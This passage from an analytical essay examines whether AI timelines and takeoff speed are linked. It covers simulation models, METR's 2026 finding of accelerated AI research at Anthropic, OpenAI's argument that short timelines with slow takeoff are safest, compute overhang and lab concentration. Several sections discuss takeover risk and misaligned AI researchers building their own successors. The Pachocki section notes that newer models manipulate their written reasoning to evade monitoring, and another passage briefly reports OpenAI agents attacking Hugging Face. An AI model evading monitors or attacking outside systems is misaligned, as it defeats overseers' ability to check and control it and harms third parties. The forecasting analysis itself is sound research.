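Part of the correlation comes from inputs that affect several stages. For example, if ideas get harder to find only slowly, AI's help with research makes the superhuman coder arrive sooner and then shortens the takeoff. This part of the correlation follows from the model's structure, so it is as credible as that structure.

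The modellers put in the other part themselves by specifying that inputs governing how fast coding ability improves should correlate with inputs governing how fast research taste improves. This choice is reasonable, since the same training methods may improve both. But, as with Davidson's correlated inputs, the resulting link is an assumption, and testing it would require evidence from outside the model, such as measurements of whether AI systems that improve quickly at coding also improve quickly at choosing experiments. The 17 and 35 percent figures combine both parts.

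The comparison also omits a third connection, because b does not account for compute growth. One reader noticed that slowing the growth of the time horizon lengthened the takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four. A developer of the model suspected that this was because compute grows more slowly after a later start, and tested the idea by delaying the Automated Coder to about 2040 in three ways. The takeoffs all lasted between 4 years 2 months and 4 years 3 months, so the start date seemed to matter much more than the cause of the delay. A correlation based on the length of takeoff would therefore probably be stronger than one based on b. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, doubts that the link even has the right sign.

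### When one or two inputs decide the date

Critics of the earlier AI 2027 timelines model objected that one or two terms largely determined its answer, however many inputs it listed. One was the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the previous one, an unlimited number of doublings takes only 6/0.1 = 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within five years from any starting point. The table compares this with steady doubling, using a working year of 2,000 hours.

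| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Steady six-month doublings | Each doubling 10 percent faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 working year | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 hour | 125 working years | 9.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 1 second | 125 working years | 14.9 years | 4.8 years |

If each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, a 3,600-fold error in the starting horizon changes the date by only about six months, and making the requirement 125 times harder adds ten months. A simulation could therefore include wide uncertainty about both and still produce a narrow range of dates. The rate of acceleration and the length of the first doubling would almost entirely determine the date.

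An input can therefore have little effect on the forecast even if it is uncorrelated with the others. The formula for the effective number of dimensions also applies here if each eigenvalue is replaced by the share of the forecast's variance that one independent input contributes. If one of six inputs contributes 60 percent, another 20 percent and the other four 5 percent each, the effective number is 1/(0.6² + 0.2² + 4 × 0.05²), or about 2.4, so a long list of uncertain inputs is not evidence that a forecast has covered many independent possibilities.

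The modellers defend accelerating doublings on theoretical grounds. They expect AI eventually to outperform humans on tasks of any length, and an ordinary exponential trend never reaches that point. They let users choose a steady trend, and published a sensitivity analysis showing that some inputs matter much more than others. They did concede that the earlier model had not properly allowed for diminishing returns to software research, and that a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could automate coding.

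The choice of trend still matters a great deal. Under Kokotajlo's settings, assuming steady doublings delays the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon doubles every four months, as it had recently. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accept that disagreement about this trend can lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways of dating the Automated Coder, one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers and one that uses AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which is somewhat reassuring, although the same people chose the settings for all of them.

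The sensitivity analysis also helps to explain why timelines and takeoff are only moderately linked. Many inputs affect both, but the date of the Automated Coder depends most on how the time horizon grows and how long it must be to automate coding, while the length of takeoff depends most on how quickly research taste improves.

### What moved together in the revisions

The December 2025 model forecasts longer timelines and a slower takeoff than its predecessor. With median inputs, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before that coder arrives. Revised inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experimental compute added about a year each. Forecast takeoff is slower mainly because the modellers changed how they estimate how quickly research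 taste improves.

Both changes reflect a lower estimate of how much automated research speeds up progress. But the modellers lowered that estimate through separate revisions to different parts of the model. They also began to include compute growth during takeoff, which made very slow takeoffs less likely. A single rebuild by one team is weak evidence that timelines and takeoff speed are linked in the world.

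The team's personal adjustments went the other way. Eli Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and data shortages. Yet Lifland raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43 to 60 percent, because the model leaves out automated chip production and wider economic automation. Kokotajlo also adjusted toward a later date and a faster takeoff. Factors the model omits can therefore produce a negative correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff, even if its inputs produce a positive one.

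Another forecast linked timelines and takeoff by construction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was running at 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If that rate continued, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Applying one multiplier to the whole calendar delays the start of takeoff and lengthens it in the same proportion, so any correlation between the two results from the arithmetic alone. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

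In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He had shortened his estimate of the coding horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and had cut his estimate of the horizon required from three years to one. In the model, these inputs affect takeoff mainly by changing when it starts, so the revision implies a faster takeoff only to the extent that an earlier start does.

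By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Timelines had become slightly shorter, but the August model also assumed that AI could benefit from better software only after a new training run, which lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff. The arrival and takeoff forecasts had now moved in opposite directions, because evidence about current AI shortened timelines while a delay that the model had previously left out slowed takeoff.

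### METR's estimate and the November revision

Much stronger evidence of acceleration came in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had sent staff to Anthropic between August and October to examine internal data and interview employees. The assessment concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

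Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

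The AI Futures team estimated from METR's findings that AI alone had caused a 1.7-fold acceleration, which is roughly what 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 implies. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

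The low probability makes sense because a 1.7-fold acceleration in overall progress requires a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute also contributes to progress, so algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to algorithmic progress. By this reasoning, a 1.7-fold acceleration implies that AI makes researchers' labour about four to six times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

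In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers twice as fast, with the speedup's excess over 1 doubling every five months. That would have given a speedup of about 2.5-fold by November for programming, which is only part of research. This rough comparison shows why a 1.7-fold speedup was very unlikely in the model. The December rebuild had also reduced how much AI helps in the model before it automates coding. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's inputs and structure, but could not settle on an explanation for the error.

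To update the forecast, they kept the existing input distributions, discarded the simulation runs that did not match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026, and looked at when the remaining runs produced a superhuman AI researcher. The median was February 2027. In a typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, so it needed little more improvement to become a superhuman researcher, and automation continued to speed up progress.

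Filtering changes every input at once, including those that affect takeoff. Runs with a large boost from AI by November tend to have powerful automated research, so they also tend to have faster progress later. Filtering thus uses the correlation in the model to forecast later progress from evidence about the present. If the modellers assumed too strong a correlation between coding and research taste, filtering will carry that mistake into the new forecast.

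A second measurement makes the result less extreme. When the team also required an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2-fold in May 2026, the forecast moved later. Going from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold in six months is fast, but the runs selected for November alone had typically accelerated even faster. Simpler methods also gave later dates:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations filtered on 1.7-fold in November | February 2027 |
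| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Boost to research per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

These methods draw heavily on the same company's data, so they provide less evidence than five independent forecasts would. The February date also makes little allowance for uncertainty in the measurement. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3-fold or as high as 3-fold. If the figure for all developers, 1.4, were closer to the truth and AI still accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3-fold.

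Filtering also assumes that the model is sound and only its inputs were uncertain. Suppose a forecaster had given a 90 percent chance to the AI Futures Model, under which a 1.7-fold acceleration had a chance of just under 4 percent, and a 10 percent chance to an alternative under which it had a 40 percent chance. After seeing that acceleration, the forecaster should consider the alternative slightly more likely than the AI Futures Model, at 53 percent. When something this unlikely under a model seems to happen, rebuilding the model may be more useful than selecting the few runs that produced it.

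All the team's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo previously gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent, so they consider it quite possible that AI would go from automating AI research to matching experts at nearly everything within months.

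### Forecasters who moved and forecasters who did not

Cotra called METR's findings the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She estimated that doubling overall progress would now require roughly a tenfold boost to researchers' labour, close to the 12-fold boost Anthropic staff reported informally. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year.

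The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year. Mowshowitz revised his own view only slightly because he had already taken similar statements by Anthropic and OpenAI seriously. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

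Several forecasters therefore revised their forecasts in the same direction within two weeks, but they were responding to the same report, so their agreement adds little to METR's evidence. The size of each revision also depended on what the forecaster had believed before, so it is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later became less comfortable with that position. Tadepalli's main objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), concerns the link between timelines and takeoff. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, so its findings are not evidence about whether AI will then struggle to become an expert in other fields, perhaps for lack of data. The findings are evidence for an earlier superhuman AI researcher, but a shorter gap between that milestone and top-expert-dominating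 AI still depends on the model's assumptions.

Tadepalli also thinks the estimate of AI's share of the acceleration may be too high. Researchers who become more productive have more ideas worth testing, so a lab should give them more compute for experiments. Doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without extra help from AI. AI assistance and experimental compute would then rise together, creating the same identification problem as with compute and staff.

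The reported productivity gains are another weak point. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of them to losing its frontier models. This assumes that a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, so a sevenfold gain in speed is worth a 49-fold gain in staff. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only about 40 percent of headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only 1.3-fold by the same formula. The comparison is not quite fair, since GPT-5.2 was already useful and the researchers worked at a different company, but it is a good reason to distrust the informal 12-fold figure.

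The writer Ramez Naam rejects the extrapolations entirely. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would be a reason to expect automated research later than the benchmark trend implies.

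### Dates and risk estimates

Some forecasters have become more concerned about risk as they have come to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz himself thinks humanity could realistically lose control of its future during 2027, though he considers this unlikely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic on a narrower point, that catastrophic risk from the models that existed in mid-July was low, although those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

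The forecast probability of a takeover by a certain date has to rise when superintelligence is expected sooner, even if opinions about alignment do not change. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of leading to a takeover soon after it arrives. If the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 goes from 10 to 50 percent, the chance of a takeover by about then goes from 2 to 10 percent. The increase follows from how the takeover forecast is defined, since it includes the chance that superintelligence arrives by that date, and is not evidence about whether alignment has become harder.

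Lifland and colleagues also give reasons why an early arrival would itself be more dangerous. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They also expect that if a company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, an early arrival would leave less time for alignment research and give the first developer a smaller lead.

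## The argument that short timelines and slow takeoff are safest

If AI that is generally smarter than humans (AGI) arrives early, there may be less time for alignment research, but OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued in February 2023 that this could still be the safer outcome. In a note to that statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, divided possible futures into four quadrants, according to whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff, the progression from the first AGI to more powerful successors, is slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines and slow takeoff "the safest quadrant". He argued that early AGI would make coordination easier and leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use.

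Late AGI followed by slow takeoff would presumably be safer still, since it adds time before takeoff without removing any during it. The case for early AGI therefore depends on a correlation between timelines and takeoff speed. Early AGI has to make slow takeoff more likely, by enough to make up for the years lost before takeoff.

### From early AGI to a safe takeoff

Two writers from outside OpenAI set out the full argument later in 2023, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They did not entirely believe it but found it stronger than they had expected. It has four steps:

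1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one, because governments have time to respond and researchers can use each generation of AI to help align the next.
2. Early AGI makes such a takeoff more likely, because little spare compute has built up and the few leading labs can agree to slow down.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and regulators can react to real problems.
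4. Alignment is easy enough for people to solve during a slow takeoff.

Lab concentration matters in the second step of the argument. In 2023 there were few frontier labs, all of them Western, and most acknowledged the risks of AI. Over time, more labs could catch up or split off from existing ones, and an agreement that included Chinese labs would be harder to reach. But a slow takeoff also gives rivals time to catch up, as the two writers concede, so it reduces the concentration that makes agreement easier. They hope that if AGI comes early enough, the current leaders will still be ahead.

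The blogger Scott Alexander reconstructed similar reasoning in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). A careful lab with a two-year lead can use it only once. Slowing down now would give alignment researchers two more years with weak chatbots, while waiting until just before AI becomes dangerous would give them two more years with systems close to the dangerous ones. Alexander was sceptical, because such leads had not lasted. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and several companies had comparable models within months of OpenAI's advances. The plan also requires companies that raced early to become cautious later, when they could be releasing lucrative products.

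### How unused compute shortens takeoff

The stockpile mechanism is clearest when research halts. Suppose governments stop capability research just before AI can automate machine learning engineering, but chip factories keep running. When research resumes, developers have far more chips than they would otherwise have had at that level of AI capability, so takeoff is faster.

The equations in *Agreements Have a Clock* give a sense of the size of this effect. Compute doubles every six months, and research speeds up with the square root of the compute it uses. Takeoff runs from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Applying the equations to halts of different lengths gives these results:

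| Length of halt | Compute when research resumes | Length of takeoff | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 4× | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 64× | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A two-year halt adds 24 months before takeoff and shortens takeoff itself by 11.5 months. It therefore loses more than it gains if a month during takeoff is worth more than about two months beforehand. One reader of the 2023 forum post guessed almost the same ratio, with six months gained now for three lost later. Another thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. But the alignment researchers Alexander spoke to said that existing models already kept them fully occupied, and that more advanced ones would help only somewhat.

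The effect is smaller if compute grows more slowly. At 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, a two-year halt would shorten an 18-month takeoff to about nine months. A halt that also covered chip production would build no stockpile. One reader thought this would be easier to coordinate for chip factories than for software, because the factories depend on a fragile international supply chain. A reader of *Planning for AGI and beyond* criticized Altman, asking why someone worried about a compute overhang would raise money to manufacture more AI chips.

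Undiscovered improvements can accumulate too. Alexander points out that if people do little AI research now, they may miss easy ways to get better performance from existing chips. A moderately superhuman AI could then find those improvements itself and become far more capable before anyone noticed. If people have already found most of them, the AI has to wait for more chips, which are slow to build and hard to hide.

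Even if early AGI slows takeoff, the earliest possible date is not necessarily the best. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55 to 90 percent more than on long ones. Long timelines do worse partly because the years before superintelligence may carry a high risk of war between great powers. These estimates rest on judgement, but they suggest that someone can think delay has drawbacks without concluding that developers should hurry.

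### Why simulations find the opposite

Davidson's takeoff model and the AI Futures Model both associate early AGI with fast takeoff, which contradicts the second step of OpenAI's argument. The two sides are asking different questions, however. The simulations mainly compare worlds in which AGI is easy to build with worlds in which it is hard. OpenAI's argument compares what happens in one world if people work on AGI quickly or slowly. Whether late AGI brings a faster or a slower takeoff depends on why it is late:

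| Why AGI comes late | What happens to compute in the meantime | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs more compute than expected | Developers use it in ever larger training runs | Slower |
| Investment or chip production slows | Less of it accumulates | Slower |
| Nobody has found a necessary idea | It grows past what the eventual method needs | Faster |
| Governments halt research but not chip production | It accumulates unused | Faster |

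Both signs can therefore be right, depending on the question. Someone who learns only that AGI will be late should weigh all four explanations, while a lab deciding whether to speed up should consider what its own decision would change. As one critic of the forum post put it, nobody can simply choose slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology.

The word "overhang" adds to the confusion because readers have understood it in two ways. One reader of *Planning for AGI and beyond* objected that the overhang should be largest if AGI comes very soon, since developers could still increase the compute they use many times over. The same room for growth shortens takeoff in Davidson's model when AGI is easy. Another reader took Altman to mean that after a ten-year delay, chips would have improved so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. In that sense,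 the overhang is small if AGI comes early.

Daniel Kokotajlo suspects that the second sense may matter more, even though it would reverse a result of his own group's model. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he writes that part of him expects takeoff to be extremely fast if AGI comes late. He reasons that vast amounts of compute would have accumulated by then, and that the first methods to reach the relevant abilities would probably use it inefficiently, leaving large improvements for AI to find.

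Under the research equation used for compute slowdowns, he would be right if AGI requires a new method whose efficiency starts low. In that equation, algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is experimental compute and A is the efficiency already achieved. If research continues steadily while the world waits for AGI, A rises along with E, and the extra chips only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But a new method would start with a large E and a small A. With λ at an illustrative 0.5, having 100 times as much experimental compute when the method arrives would make it improve ten times as fast at first.

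Whether AI labour can replace compute also affects how much a stockpile matters. Whitfill and Wu show that if it can't, software progress on a fixed number of chips becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as research advances, which would let even human researchers set off an explosion. If ideas don't get easier to find, takeoff needs more chips, which a stockpile could supply immediately. If AI labour can replace compute, a lab depends less on its stockpile for experiments, though it could still use the chips to run more AI researchers.

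### Telling the two apart

The clearest evidence would be how much compute the first AI able to automate AI research used, and how AI had progressed until then. If ability had risen steadily with compute, and the training run was about as large as any developer could manage, little spare compute would be left to speed up takeoff. If progress had stalled for years while chips accumulated, and a new method then succeeded using a small fraction of them, takeoff should be fast. Developers would also be able to make the new method much more efficient within months.

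Reasoning models may already be a small example of this. From 2024, developers rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Kokotajlo considered this a very plausible explanation for faster progress since then, and expected the boost to fade once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute. Applying a new method to a large stock of chips would produce this kind of temporary boost. But the boost has not obviously faded, and AI increasingly helps with research, which makes the later data hard to interpret.

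If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened had it been automated later. A long halt at one lab would then be the best available test of whether compute accumulated during a delay speeds up later progress. If it does, the lab should progress faster than its earlier trend after it resumes, and recover part of the lost ground. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. But a pause would probably have to last many months, and cover experiments as well as large training runs, to be informative.

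### Two meanings of alignment difficulty

The third and fourth steps of the argument concern alignment. "Alignment is hard" can mean that making advanced AI safe takes a lot of work, or that people will probably fail to do the work in time. The chance of failure depends partly on takeoff speed by definition, because a faster takeoff leaves less time for the same work.

*Agreements Have a Clock* illustrates the difference. In its scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. If two countries race at full speed, the probability of a catastrophe is 80 percent. If both first pause capability research for a year and continue safety research, it falls to 27 percent. These figures follow from assumed inputs and are weak evidence about the real risk, but the alignment problem is equally hard in both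 cases, and only the time available differs.

A researcher who asks experts how likely an alignment failure is will therefore find a correlation with takeoff speed, even if the experts think takeoff speed is unrelated to how much work alignment requires. To measure whether those two are linked, the researcher would have to ask about the amount of work directly, for example in years of effort by today's field.

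Calendar time may also be the wrong measure once AI does most of the research. A fast takeoff would then speed up alignment research as well as capability research, and the outcome would depend on which gains more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that AI could accelerate safety research but doubt that every safeguard would keep up. Defences against cyberattacks could advance at the speed of AI, but vaccines would lag because people have to manufacture and administer them, while a virus spreads by itself. Humans who no longer take part in AI research could also lose the expertise to notice when something has gone wrong.

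### Is alignment harder when takeoff is slow?

There is a decent argument that slow takeoff and hard alignment go together. Takeoff will be slow if extra research effort produces little progress, for instance because small experiments are a poor guide to how large systems behave. The same obstacle would make alignment research less productive. If small experiments are a good guide, both capabilities and alignment research should go quickly, so a fast takeoff would tend to come with easier alignment.

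The link could also run the other way. If general intelligence has a simple core that someone could discover largely from first principles, AI might improve very suddenly after that discovery. Safety methods developed on earlier systems might then fail on the new one, so alignment would be harder in scenarios with faster takeoff.

OpenAI's experience offers some support for a common cause. Its 2023 statement described safety and capability progress as "correlated in many ways" and credited its best safety work to its most capable models. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave two examples of alignment advances that came with general progress: training on human feedback, and reading the reasoning steps that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But the same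 progress is making written reasoning less reliable as a check, since newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. This account contains evidence for both a positive and a negative correlation, and it comes from only one company, so it can't settle which is right.

People's opinions seem to run opposite to the first argument. Some alignment researchers have noticed that people who expect alignment to take a lot of work also tend to expect fast takeoff. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whose case for pessimism relies partly on a sudden jump in AI ability. This pattern could arise because people adopt whole arguments rather than making separate estimates. In a survey of 111 AI experts, beliefs about AI risk also came in clusters.

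The sign matters because it changes the chance of failure. Suppose the amount of alignment work people can do during takeoff and the amount they need to do are each uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction. The table gives the chance that people do less than they need to, assuming both amounts follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. All figures are illustrative.

| Median work possible during takeoff | Slow takeoff goes with hard alignment (r = 0.5) | No link | Fast takeoff goes with hard alignment (r = 0.5) |
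|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the work required | 17% | 25% | 29% |
| One third of the work required | 83% | 75% | 71% |

If takeoff tends to be slow when alignment is hard, people tend to get extra time when they need it most, so the outcome matches the typical case more often. Optimists should then become more optimistic and pessimists more pessimistic. If takeoff tends to be fast when alignment is hard, both should be less certain of the outcome.

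A reader of the forum post defended OpenAI's strategy with numbers based on the second pattern. In one world, takeoff is fast, alignment is hard, and humanity has a 1 percent chance of survival, or zero if companies speed up. In the other, spare compute matters, alignment is merely tricky, and speeding up raises the chance of survival from 5 to 50 percent. If the two worlds are equally likely, speeding up raises the average chance from 3 to 25 percent. Nearly all of the gain comes from the guess of 50 percent. The example also leaves out worlds in which takeoff is slow but alignment is hard, where using up spare compute early might gain little.

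### How a leading lab could pull away

A lab that automates its own research can gain a larger advantage even if its rivals stay the same number of months behind. If progress became ten times as fast, the gap of just under two months between the two leading labs would equal almost 20 months of progress at today's pace. Open-weight models, now six to seven months behind in cyber capability, would be at least five years behind by the same measure.

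Chan and co-authors, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Pachocki, consider a tenfold acceleration possible. Their calculation uses the returns to research effort, r, which compares how fast the effective research workforce grows with how fast ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They estimate that one frontier developer's current compute could run an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, whereas the frontier companies now employ thousands. They warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that this prospect might tempt rivals to attack first.

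Training time would slow this process. A large run can take three months or more, longer than the current gap between the leaders, so a rival might have a comparable model before the leader finished using its own to build the next one. Improving an existing model repeatedly, without a new training run, could weaken this limit.

### How rivals could keep up

Rivals can also copy the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* models the follower's speed as a + δG, where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. In the main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying. Copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely.

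If the leader keeps going at a steady speed ν, the same equation shows that the gap in capability settles at (ν − a)/δ. Dividing by ν gives the lag in months, (1 − a/ν)/δ, which cannot exceed 1/δ. Copying at the scenario's fixed rate δ of 10.6 percent a month therefore keeps the follower less than nine and a half months behind, however fast the leader moves. It does not limit the gap in capability, which grows more than tenfold if the leader becomes ten times as fast and the follower's own research does not speed up.

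The value of δ follows from an assumed initial lag of six months and catch-up time of twelve months, not from measurement. A simpler version of the calculation would put copying's share of the follower's progress at 58 percent if the initial lag were eight months, and at 94 percent if it were four.

A leader can restrict some of the ways rivals copy it. Rivals can train on the outputs of a released model, a method called distillation. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its first reasoning model partly to prevent this, but more importantly to keep that reasoning useful for safety monitoring. A lab that keeps its best models for internal research gives rivals no outputs to train on, so distillation could slow down just as the leader accelerates. Theft would still be possible. Open-weight releases help only developers whose own models are less advanced, so they don't help a rival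 two months behind the leader.

Chip supply also limits how far one lab can get ahead. Software improvements can feed back into research almost immediately, but Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Labs also buy from many of the same suppliers, so a lead in software does not quickly give a lab chips that its rivals can't get. The leader could earn more and outbid its rivals, but only over time. A fast takeoff would leave less time for the leader to do this but also less time for rivals to copy it, so the overall effect on concentration is uncertain. Kokotajlo expects events to resemble those in *AI 2027*, but he doesn't expect any company to lead by as much as the fictional one does.

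### OpenAI's position in 2026

The small gap between the leaders puts OpenAI's coordination argument in doubt. There are still few frontier labs, but none has a long enough lead that it could safely give it up alone. Pachocki says OpenAI is directing its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. According to Kahn, the company's agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

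Pachocki nevertheless hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards, and believes that no lab can responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer. The best reason he sees for training smarter models quickly is to build defences against other dangerous AI, which is a different argument from avoiding a compute overhang. Kahn calls his position circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The position is at least consistent with slowing down at some point, which the 2023 argument also required labs to do during takeoff. OpenAI still expects a gradual transition in one respect, since The Decoder reports that it now anticipates AGI through steady improvements instead of a single breakthrough.

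### When AI changes the physical world

Ajeya Cotra's essay *Not all short timelines are created equal* offers another explanation for why people with equally short timelines disagree about danger. She suspects that many who worry little about extinction expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the real world. She proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. If AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in these fields by 2028, the question is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring.

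On the fast view, AI first improves itself for months with little visible effect outside the labs. It then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the view Cotra calls slow, AI must also automate the physical production of chips and everything else it depends on, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or merely avoid stagnation.

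This measure also shows how much lab concentration depends on takeoff speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten years of progress per year, a six-month lead in AI would be worth five years of technology. For a six-month lead to be worth the centuries in weapons that Cotra mentions, there would have to be at least 400 years of progress per year. If AI made progress only 1.5 times as fast, the same lead would be worth nine months, which few people would call decisive.

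The argument for rapid change starts with research effort, which grows by less than 5 percent a year worldwide. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, so total effort should surge once AI's share becomes comparable to humanity's. One objection is that something other than thinking may limit physical progress. Chan and colleagues mention experiments, specialised materials and regulation as possible sources of delay. Sarma and colleagues describe another objection, that general-purpose technologies have historically taken decades to transform economies. On this view, power in past technological revolutions shifted to the countries that spread a technology widely, which were not always those that invented it. Advocates of rapid change reply that advanced AI, unlike earlier technologies, might remove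 the obstacles to its own adoption.

Cotra's essay also suggests why some forecasters appear to expect short timelines and slow takeoff, the quadrant OpenAI prefers. People with timelines of one or two years often mean a milder form of AGI, so they place the start of takeoff at a lower level of ability, and its end seems further away. This difference in definitions alone would make short timelines go with slow takeoff across forecasters. Cotra expects that in reality short timelines go with fast takeoff, because whatever makes takeoff slow probably also delays full automation of science. Her expectation agrees with the simulations.

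Her claim that the remaining disagreement is mostly about this kind of timeline is an informed impression, and she gives no survey data to support it. The pace of physical progress affects how much harm a misaligned AI could do and how quickly, but not whether the AI would be misaligned. Two people could both expect centuries of progress within a few years and still disagree about the risk of extinction because one thinks alignment takes far more work than the other does. Asking forecasters to estimate the risk at one stated pace of physical progress would show how much of the disagreement remains.

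## A survey of 111 experts whose beliefs fall into two clusters

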